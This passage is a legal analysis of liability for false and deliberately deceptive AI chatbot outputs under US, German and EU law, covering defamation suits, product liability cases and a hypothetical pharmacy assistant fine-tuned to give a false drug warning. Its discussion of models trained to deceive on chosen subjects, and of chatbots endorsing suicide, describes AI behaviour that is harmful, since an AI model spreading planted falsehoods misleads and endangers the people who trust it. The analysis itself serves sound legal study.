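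According to Starbuck's complaint, most of the outputs came from Gemma, a family of open-weight models that Google releases mainly for developers. Google distinguished consumer products from developer models in a letter to Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had complained that Gemma generated a false rape accusation against her. Blackburn replied that Google's flagship Gemini model did not produce the accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that the harm came from Google's own design choices. The comparison suggests that Google could have prevented the error, but not that anyone intended it. The distinction between consumer and developer models may matter more to publication, because a tool used mainly by programmers has fewer readers who would take its answers about a politician as fact.

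Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google on July 24, 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Federal courts are stricter and require the claim to be plausible. Starbuck said two people had approached him about what Google's AI had produced, one of them after a mothers' group looked up his biography. Adams thought this was enough to allege publication, even without their names. She declined to rely on Google's disclaimers because the record did not show their wording or who had seen them. She also accepted Starbuck's fear of attack as sufficient injury at this stage.

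On actual malice, Adams relied partly on the warnings to Google and the invented sources. She also considered Starbuck's allegation that Google had built the bias in deliberately. His evidence was an answer from Gemini that described its errors about him as "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically. Another answer gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false information about him. Google objected that Starbuck called the chatbot unreliable except when its answers helped his case.

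Adams acknowledged that the theory might be sensational. But with no evidence yet available, she would not rule out that the model could examine its own design and had described it correctly. If the description was correct, she wrote, Google would have acted deliberately as well as recklessly.

A chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, because a model can generate a false motive as easily as a fake news article. According to Starbuck's complaint, for example, Bard told him that Google had apologised, which he says never happened. The complaint also describes a more useful comparison, in which Bard produced arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to produce them for executing the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One pair of questions cannot establish political targeting, but many such pairs might.

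The ruling lets Starbuck seek internal records and testimony from Google. It does not establish whether anyone at Google designed the bias, whether any of the 22 outputs reached a third party, or what effect a disclaimer has. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. Google's motion did not raise Section 230, the platform-immunity statute, but Google may still try to use it.

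### Why Walters lost and others may not

A claim can fail once the court has evidence, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a radio host known for supporting gun rights, sued after a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit and the output said that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit made no such accusation. The Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia let the case go ahead in January 2024, in its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint*, but it ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

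*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes three separate grounds for the decision. First, the court found no defamatory meaning, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen its warnings and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters failed to prove either negligence or actual malice. Third, Walters admitted suffering no actual damage and had not requested a retraction, which was required for punitive damages.

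The court's reasoning on negligence matters most for ordinary hallucinations. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's precautions industry-leading. Goldman, a law professor, points out that a company as large as OpenAI helps set the industry standard that courts then use to judge it.

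Adams gave several reasons for not following *Walters* in Starbuck's case. The Georgia judge had evidence about what the reader saw and believed, while Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck also alleged prior warnings and deliberate design, neither of which Walters had shown. Google cited no decision on whether a disclaimer protects a company that publishes a falsehood on purpose. It would be odd for a disclaimer to do so, since a general warning about mistakes does not disclose a planned falsehood.

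Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has alleged much more concrete harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading, in Google searches, that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. If the customers testify to this, Wolf River can show that people believed the statement and that it lost business as a result. It may need to prove only negligence, unless the court considers it a public figure.

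No court appears to have ruled on the merits of Wolf River's claim by early December 2026. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January, according to Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The judge held that Google had missed the deadline for moving the case, which ran from a letter Wolf River had sent it claiming more than $24 million in damages.

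A federal case in Illinois also concerns the effect of a warning. James Keene, who says he worked undercover for the FBI, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. In September 2026 the court let part of his claim proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his new allegation that the false statements continued into late September, long after he had told Google about them. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to call the later statements accidents that nobody knew about. Keene would still have to show that the people responsible knew of the problem and could reasonably have fixed it.

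### Two German orders against false AI statements

Campact, a German campaigning organisation, obtained an order against xAI within seven weeks of a false post by Grok. On August 6, 2025, Grok had replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, with the comment that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

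Hamburg's regional court banned the claim on September 23 without an oral hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). The claim was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was probably true. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point. The court also rejected the argument that users would discount a statement because an AI system had written it. Grok presented its answers as based on facts, which in the court's view made users more likely to believe them. xAI operated the Grok account and had adopted the statements as its own by displaying them there.

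The order does not discuss whether anyone at xAI meant to harm Campact. It is an interim order, which a German court can grant quickly on provisional evidence. The dispute was valued at 10,000 euros, but each breach of the order could cost xAI up to 250,000 euros.

The Munich judgment of May 28, 2026 on Google's AI Overviews gives much fuller reasons. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced a summary beginning with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word for "scam". The summary linked the publishers to other companies accused of dubious practices and advised readers what to do. One of its main sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

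The publishers sent Google a warning letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form. They used it, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. The false summary eventually disappeared, but LG München I still issued an interim injunction because Google had not signed a promise backed by a penalty and its system might produce the claims again.

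Under German law, a person whose rights have been violated can demand an end to the violation without proving fault, so it did not help Google to argue that it had not known the summary was false. Google also argued that users could check the links. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse it, and that the summaries would be far less useful if everyone had to check them. The court suggested that a duty to examine a particular statement might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained.

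The court gave chatbot companies less protection for opinions than American law probably would. It classed the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects strongly. But the opinion rested on a false connection with other companies, and an algorithm had produced it rather than a person expressing a conviction. The court therefore gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than the publishers' reputation.

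The court refused, however, to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it was false. Google said the case concerned narrow errors and that it would appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

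### How much deliberate targeting matters

In an American court, evidence that someone ordered the falsehood can make fault much easier to prove. If a company trains its chatbot to tell users that a critic has a fraud conviction, and the manager who approved the training examples knows the critic has none, the company has acted with actual malice. A private plaintiff could also easily prove negligence, and the company could not rely on the precautions that helped OpenAI against Walters. The plaintiff must still prove that the statement reached someone and caused any injury that the state's law requires.

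However, a company can target a person without knowingly lying about them. It might instruct its chatbot to be as negative as possible about a rival's chief executive, and the model might then invent a conviction. The company wanted to damage the executive but did not choose that lie. Its hostile motive is evidence of actual malice but is not enough to prove it. A court could well call the company reckless, because models are known to invent facts and the instruction encouraged negative ones. But the company would argue that it expected true criticism, and the American cases so far do not settle the point.

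A chatbot may also target a company without making any false statements. One that never mentions a rival's product, or describes it only in unflattering opinions, may lose the rival a great deal of business without defaming anyone, because defamation law protects reputations only from falsehoods. Competition law might apply if the company behind the chatbot is dominant.

In Germany, evidence of intent would make little difference to an injunction. Campact would have been entitled to its order whether xAI had planned the false claim or Grok had produced it by accident. Intent matters more for compensation, which generally requires intent or negligence, including under the Unfair Competition Act.

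### The maker of the generic

The pharmacy's false warning is about a drug, which complicates a defamation claim by the company that makes it. Calling a medicine unsafe may imply that its maker knowingly sells something dangerous, but American courts do not readily assume that it does. If several companies make the same generic, each would also have to show that customers understood the warning to be about its own product.

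Trade libel, also called product disparagement, is a better fit. It covers false statements about the quality of someone's goods. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement, knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and caused a specific financial loss. Some states apply different standards of fault. The pharmacy knew its warning was false, so the fault requirement would be easy to meet.

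Loss would be harder to prove. The maker would need to identify lost sales, or at least a fall in sales not explained by price changes or new competitors. The pharmacy's records might show which customers received the warning and then stopped ordering the drug. But the sums may be small for a cheap generic. If 300 patients switched, and each had earned the maker $50 a year, the annual loss would be $15,000, probably less than the cost of the lawsuit.

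The maker could also sue under the federal Lanham Act, which covers advertising that misrepresents a business's goods and harms its sales or reputation. The maker would not have to prove that the pharmacy knew the statement was false, and a court could also order the pharmacy to stop. The pharmacy might argue that a private answer to one customer is not "commercial advertising or promotion", which the statute requires. That argument seems weak if the assistant gives every customer who asks the same warning and then recommends the pharmacy's supplement.

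The maker may care more about stopping the claims quickly than about winning damages, because patients are already giving up the drug. American courts are reluctant to ban allegedly defamatory speech before trial, although false advertising receives less protection. A German court could ban the claims within weeks. The maker could base its case on its business reputation, as the Munich publishers did, but it would probably do better under the Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits harmful factual claims about a competitor's goods unless the speaker can prove them true. The pharmacy would probably count as a competitor because it sells its supplement as an alternative to the drug.

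The contractor could also be liable, because it knowingly wrote the false warning into the training examples, and someone who helps create a libel can share liability for it. The base-model provider and the cloud company did not know about the warning, so an American claim that requires fault would probably fail against them. A detailed complaint from the generic's maker might change that, especially for the cloud company, which could stop running the assistant. The base-model provider could do much less, because it cannot recall an open-weight model that the contractor has already downloaded and altered.

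## Product liability in the United States

In the United States, the customer who stopped taking the drug and had a stroke would seek compensation mainly under tort law, which state courts have developed case by case. An injured person can sue over careless conduct, a false statement or a defective product. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The answer matters more for the companies that supplied the chatbot than for the pharmacy, which can be sued for lying.

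### Negligence, strict liability and defects

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Under strict product liability, a commercial seller must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. Courts widely adopted this rule from the 1960s, partly because a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers.

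The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and courts recognise three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. The third kind is a failure to warn, where the product lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

A chatbot trained to deceive works as its maker intended, so it has no manufacturing defect, but it can still have a design defect, which lies in the plan itself. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Here the alternative is the same assistant without the false training examples, which would cost no more to build and would give better advice. Courts in other states ask whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine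 v. OpenAI* make that argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It would be easier to make about the pharmacy's assistant, since patients do not expect a pharmacy to plant a false safety warning.

A failure-to-warn claim is a poor fit, because an honest warning would have to disclose the lie. But if a rival had secretly paid the contractor to plant the lie, the assistant might have a manufacturing defect, because it would differ from the design the pharmacy ordered. The pharmacy could then be liable for the stroke even though it had done nothing wrong, if a court considered the assistant a product.

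### False information in books

Courts have generally refused to treat false information as a defective product. The best-known case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), about two mushroom enthusiasts who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

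The federal appeals court for the western states, applying California law, ruled for Putnam. It reasoned that product liability was designed for physical objects, and that liability without fault for the contents of a book would discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate.

The court had to distinguish earlier cases in which judges had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on wrong data and crashed. It compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

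The pharmacy's assistant resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. Like the encyclopedia, it provides text that a patient reads and then decides whether to follow. But patients also use it as pilots use a chart, to get a specific practical result, and they can't easily check it. The remark about software helps less than it seems to, because the assistant produced exactly the result the pharmacy wanted.

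*Winter* is also a weak defence for the pharmacy because Putnam had not lied. The court noted that a plaintiff alleging fraud or intentional misrepresentation might have a stronger argument. The decision should be more useful to a company that, like Putnam, passes on material it did not write. It may also help the maker of a general chatbot that gets a fact wrong by accident, although that company built the system that composed the error, whereas Putnam only sold the book.

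### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true.

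Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway accepted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, and cited failed suits that blamed violence on video games. But she also cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver sued over the app, claiming that it distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

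Garcia complained about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about the app's design. She objected that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent material, and that it gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

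This distinction is hard to apply to selective deception, and a court could reasonably rule for either side. The pharmacy would argue that its false warning is an idea within the app, much like a bad entry in a mushroom guide. The stroke victim would argue that the defect lies in the training that made the assistant produce the warning. Conway's reasoning partly supports the victim, because she treated the harmful conversations as a result of design choices, and a character's stutter, like the false warning, is a matter of which words the model produces. But the pharmacy's defect, unlike age checks and mannerisms, can't be described without reference to a particular message.

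The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court protects, but had not explained why the similarities mattered.

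She relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which contrasted an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to remove a particular message with a language model that decides for itself what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second. By this reasoning, a planted falsehood would be more likely to count as speech than an accidental one, because a person chose the message. This would not help the pharmacy, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising, but it could help a company that had trained its chatbot to take a political position.

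### The claims against Google

Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier language model. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google" and that this made Google a component supplier.

Under the component-parts rule, as Conway set it out, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway said that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and supplied computing equipment without which the app could not have existed, and Conway found those allegations sufficient.

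Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance with it, so a company that merely should have known is not liable. On knowledge, Conway pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. On assistance, she noted that Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a platform that offers everyone the same service.

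The finding on knowledge is open to criticism. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not consider any corrective measures Google had taken since 2021. Google employees had worried that people would read too much into a model's words, but that concern applies to language models in general and is weak evidence that Google knew, years later, that a particular app was defective. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Brittain's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*.

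No appeals court reviewed these rulings. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026). A court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that all the defendants, including Google, had agreed to settle. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that they had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive but do not have to follow it.

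### Rulings in 2026

The 2026 rulings in suits against OpenAI have been mostly procedural. On February 3, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge ordered that a group of suits against the company, twelve according to National Law Review, be coordinated. Coordination does not address the merits, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The plaintiffs' allegations about ChatGPT's agreeable design are similar to those of the eight states. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing.

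In April, the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had wanted the court to defer to a similar case in state court. Courthouse News reports that the plaintiff's claims include design defect and failure to warn, but Seeborg did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

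A March 2026 verdict about social media may matter more. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, courts have not yet decided whether such features are products. The verdict suggests that a plaintiff may be able to win on negligence without a ruling on that question. Conway had likewise let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

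Chatbot companies have also argued that their systems' outputs vary too much for product liability law to apply. In a suit over another death, Google told a California federal court in May that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This argument has some force when a harmful answer is one of thousands the model might have given, but much less in the pharmacy's case, because its contractor trained the assistant to give every customer the same false warning.

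OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen what the gunman planned in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The complaint, as Rinkerman summarises it, alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous partly because it generates false or fabricated answers that appear authoritative. If a court accepted that accidental falsehoods can be a product hazard, it could hardly reject the same theory for a chatbot designed to deceive.

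The filed case most similar to the stroke victim's is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He still has to prove this, and the summary of his suit does not suggest that anyone planned the advice.

### Suppliers, later changes and misuse

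The open-weight model inside the pharmacy's assistant is a component in the ordinary sense, but it was not defective merely because someone could train it to lie, and its developer took no part in building the assistant. The stroke victim might argue that the developer should have made the model harder to retrain, but would probably need to identify a workable safer design. The Stuttgart researchers trained four models from two leading companies to mislead on a chosen subject, which suggests that such a design was not readily available in 2024.

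The developer could also cite the contractor's changes to its model as a defence. Strict liability normally requires that a product reach the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial modification made after the sale. Fine-tuning a model to give false medical warnings seems at least as great a change as cutting the hole.

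A manufacturer can still have a duty to warn about changes it could foresee. The same court said so in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder. This exception would not help the stroke victim much. The pharmacy would have learned nothing new from a warning against training the model to lie, and the developer had no contact with the pharmacy's customers.

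Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a person standing on a chair. A model developer can foresee that somebody will use its model to deceive people, because researchers have published experiments showing how. But courts are more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when a third party deliberately does wrong, and may treat that party's act as the real cause of the injury. The pharmacy could not blame its customers for misuse, because they used the assistant for its intended purpose.

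The cloud company has a good defence if it rented the pharmacy the same service it offers everyone. Conway noted that generic, routine business services do not count as substantial assistance. The allegations against Google were different because they involved specialised equipment and a close relationship with the company that built the app.

The contractor is in a much worse position, since it created the defect. It might argue that it performed a service for one client and never sold a product. That argument could defeat a strict liability claim, but because the contractor knew the warning was false and that patients would read it, the victim could still sue it for negligence or for aiding and abetting the pharmacy.

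### The stroke and the 40 euros

The stroke victim may not need product liability to sue the pharmacy. American courts have long allowed people to recover damages for physical injury caused by reasonable reliance on false information, whether the speaker lied or was careless. The pharmacy's intent could also increase the award. Rinkerman writes that courts have awarded punitive damages for intentionally selling a defectively designed product. These damages punish the defendant and are paid on top of the victim's compensation.

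Causation would be harder to prove than fault. The victim must show that the stroke probably would not have happened if they had kept taking the drug. If the drug reduces the risk of stroke by a third, about 200 of every 300 strokes among patients who stopped taking it would have happened anyway. The chance that stopping caused a particular stroke is then one in three, and civil courts require more than one in two. The victim would need evidence about their own case, such as blood-pressure readings that were normal for years and rose sharply after they stopped.

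The pharmacy might also argue that the victim should have asked a doctor before stopping a prescribed drug. In most states, this argument would reduce the award if it succeeded. In Florida, a 2023 law bars negligence claims, including product liability claims, by people who were more than half responsible for their own injury. A jury would probably not assign a patient that much blame for trusting a pharmacy, especially if the pharmacy intended the patient to trust it.

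The customer who overpaid by 40 euros probably has no product liability claim. The economic-loss rule bars product liability claims for purely financial loss when the product has injured nobody and damaged no other property. The Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where defective turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that contract and warranty law already deal with products that are worth less than the buyer paid. Most states have a similar rule.

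The rule does not necessarily bar a fraud claim. Many states make an exception for deliberate lies, and in 2013 Florida's highest court limited the rule to product liability cases. The customer could therefore sue the pharmacy for fraud or under a state deceptive-practices statute, if the amount were large enough to justify a lawsuit.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, and it would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and products that were unreasonably dangerous when they left the developer's control.

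Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The pharmacy would probably meet both conditions, since it ordered the fine-tuning and used the result to deceive its customers. The stroke victim would no longer have to rely on cases about mushroom guides and aeronautical charts to argue that the chatbot is a product. The bill's definition of harm also appears to include financial injury, which could give the customer who overpaid a claim that the economic-loss rule now blocks.

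The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

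## The EU's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, software, including AI systems, counts as a product under EU product liability law. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. As with strict liability in the United States, manufacturers cannot defend themselves by showing that they were careful. The rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Each member state must turn the rules into national law and generally may not make them stricter or more lenient.

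The new rules cover products that companies first supply in the EU after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from December 9 to close a one-day gap between the old and new rules. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is only a software update. The new rules could therefore apply if the pharmacy had launched an honest assistant in November 2026 and its contractor had added the false warning the following January.

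### Software and information

Software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, according to one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide courts. The pharmacy therefore could not argue that it only offers an online service. Under the same recital, however, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book.

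The pharmacy would probably argue that its false warning is information. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, much as the American court decided about the mushroom encyclopedia.

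Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes its answers by running, and the recital refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". Another recital treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of that product, although traffic data are also information. If every chatbot answer counted only as information, the directive would hardly ever apply to chatbots. The stroke victim seems to have the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it.

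### What makes an assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, not what the victim expected. They also consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need.

EU law applies this single test where American law distinguishes between defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Patients are entitled to expect that a pharmacy's assistant won't frighten them away from a safe drug, so a false warning about the drug makes the assistant defective, whether the pharmacy ordered the warning or a rival secretly paid the contractor to plant it. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not remove the defect, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

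Under the directive, whether a product is defective depends on its safety. An assistant that only talked customers into an overpriced but equally effective treatment would deceive them without being defective. A chatbot that describes Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist is not unsafe in this sense either. The directive therefore helps against selective deception only when the false belief can lead to physical or psychological injury, or damage to property or data.

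### Manufacturers and component makers

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The pharmacy is a manufacturer because it commissioned the assistant and offers it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries, but not for lost money. The rules apply even though customers use the assistant for free, because the pharmacy supplies it in the course of business.

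The maker of a component is also liable if the component was itself defective and made the finished product defective. The developer of the assistant's open-weight model has a good defence, because the model answered correctly about the drug until the contractor retrained it. The developer could also argue that the defect arose after the model's release. This second defence is weaker for a company that keeps control of its product, for instance because it can still supply updates. The developer cannot update a copy that the contractor has downloaded, but OpenAI and Google keep much more control over the models in the Stuttgart experiment, because customers fine-tune them through the companies' own services.

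The contractor may have a good defence. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the instructions of the company that ordered the part. This is reasonable for a bolt supplier who was told to use the wrong steel, but the article makes no exception for a supplier who knew that the instructions were meant to deceive people. The defence would not be available if a court regarded the contractor as the developer of the whole assistant. The directive also leaves ordinary national law intact, so the victim could sue the contractor under that law for deliberately causing harm.

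The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so the servers rented from the cloud company might count as one. But the company would be liable only if its own service were defective, and the servers worked properly.

If both the pharmacy and the contractor are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either of them.

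### Whether a small fine-tune is a substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is treated as the manufacturer of the modified product. The rule suits repaired and rebuilt goods best, but it also covers software.

To decide whether a modification is substantial, courts first look for a threshold in product-safety law. (The AI Act has its own test for companies that modify models.) If product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing hazard or increase the risk.

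A fine-tuner could argue that training on a few hundred false examples leaves the model largely unchanged. The Stuttgart models stayed mostly accurate outside the chosen subject. The altered model is still a system for answering questions, so arguably neither its type nor its purpose has changed. Developers of open-weight models also expect people to fine-tune them, and a careful developer may have foreseen this change.

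However, neither condition depends on how much of the product someone has changed. The hole in the moulding machine's safety gate was also small. The model's performance on one drug went from accurate to reliably false, and patients who believe it face a hazard the original did not create. The argument about foresight also has an odd consequence. If a general mention of malicious fine-tuning in a risk assessment counted as foreseeing the change, the most careful developers would make it hardest to hold anyone else responsible as a manufacturer. A court could avoid this by asking whether the developer had foreseen the particular change in performance.

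For a medical falsehood, the case for calling the fine-tune substantial seems stronger. A false answer about history would probably fail the second condition.

It is less clear whether the change happened outside the developer's control, because control includes consenting to someone else's modification and an open licence lets anyone modify the model. The German government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), similarly refers to changes made without the manufacturer's consent. Read literally, this wording would leave the developer in control of every altered copy. The directive's recitals suggest otherwise, at least for added components, because a manufacturer does not consent to them merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them. A licence that forbids deceptive uses would further help the developer.

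The pharmacy is the manufacturer of its assistant anyway, so none of this changes its position. The rule would matter more if the contractor published the altered model and a second pharmacy built it into an assistant without knowing about the false warning. The contractor would then be the manufacturer of a defective component and could not blame the second pharmacy's instructions. The second pharmacy would also be liable, but could try to recover what it paid from the contractor.

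### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Many open-weight models may not qualify for this exemption, because the recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Some developers publish a model's files without the code that produced them, or restrict what users may do with the model.

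The commercial condition is also hard to apply. The rules usually don't cover a model from a university or a charity, but they do cover one that users pay for or, often, one supplied in exchange for personal data. It is less clear whether they cover a model that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services. Under the directive, supplying a product for free can still be commercial, but the recitals add that putting software on an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial.

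When a company builds an excluded model into its own product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the model's developer is not. Suppose volunteers released a free medical model containing the false warning, and the pharmacy used it without noticing. The stroke victim could recover damages from the pharmacy under the directive, but the pharmacy could sue the volunteers only under other national law, for example for deliberate harm. A business therefore has good reason to test a free model on subjects where a wrong answer could injure someone.

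### The losses that count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, except any data used for work. Victims can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical costs and lost earnings. National law decides whether they also receive money for pain and suffering.

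The stroke is a personal injury, so it is clearly covered. A patient who developed an anxiety disorder because the warning frightened them might also have a claim, but ordinary worry would not be enough.

The customer who overpaid by 40 euros has no claim under the directive, because they lost only money, and has to rely on consumer law instead. The recitals exclude such pure economic loss unless it results from a kind of damage the directive covers. A loss this small would not in itself rule out a claim, because the old 500-euro deductible for property damage is disappearing, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Someone whose 40-euro kettle is ruined by a defective app could now claim. The generic's maker cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can.

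### Getting evidence about a hidden fine-tune

A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. To prove the defect, they need to show that the assistant was unsafe, but not that anyone planted the false warning. Evidence of the fine-tune would still help, because it would show that the warning was a lasting feature of the assistant and not a chance error that the pharmacy cannot reproduce.

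The claimant first has to sue and present enough facts to make the claim plausible. A saved conversation, medical records and repeated tests that produce the same warning would probably be enough. The court must then order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence, within limits. This could include the training examples about the drug, the instructions to the contractor and the records of the claimant's conversations. The pharmacy may also have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form.

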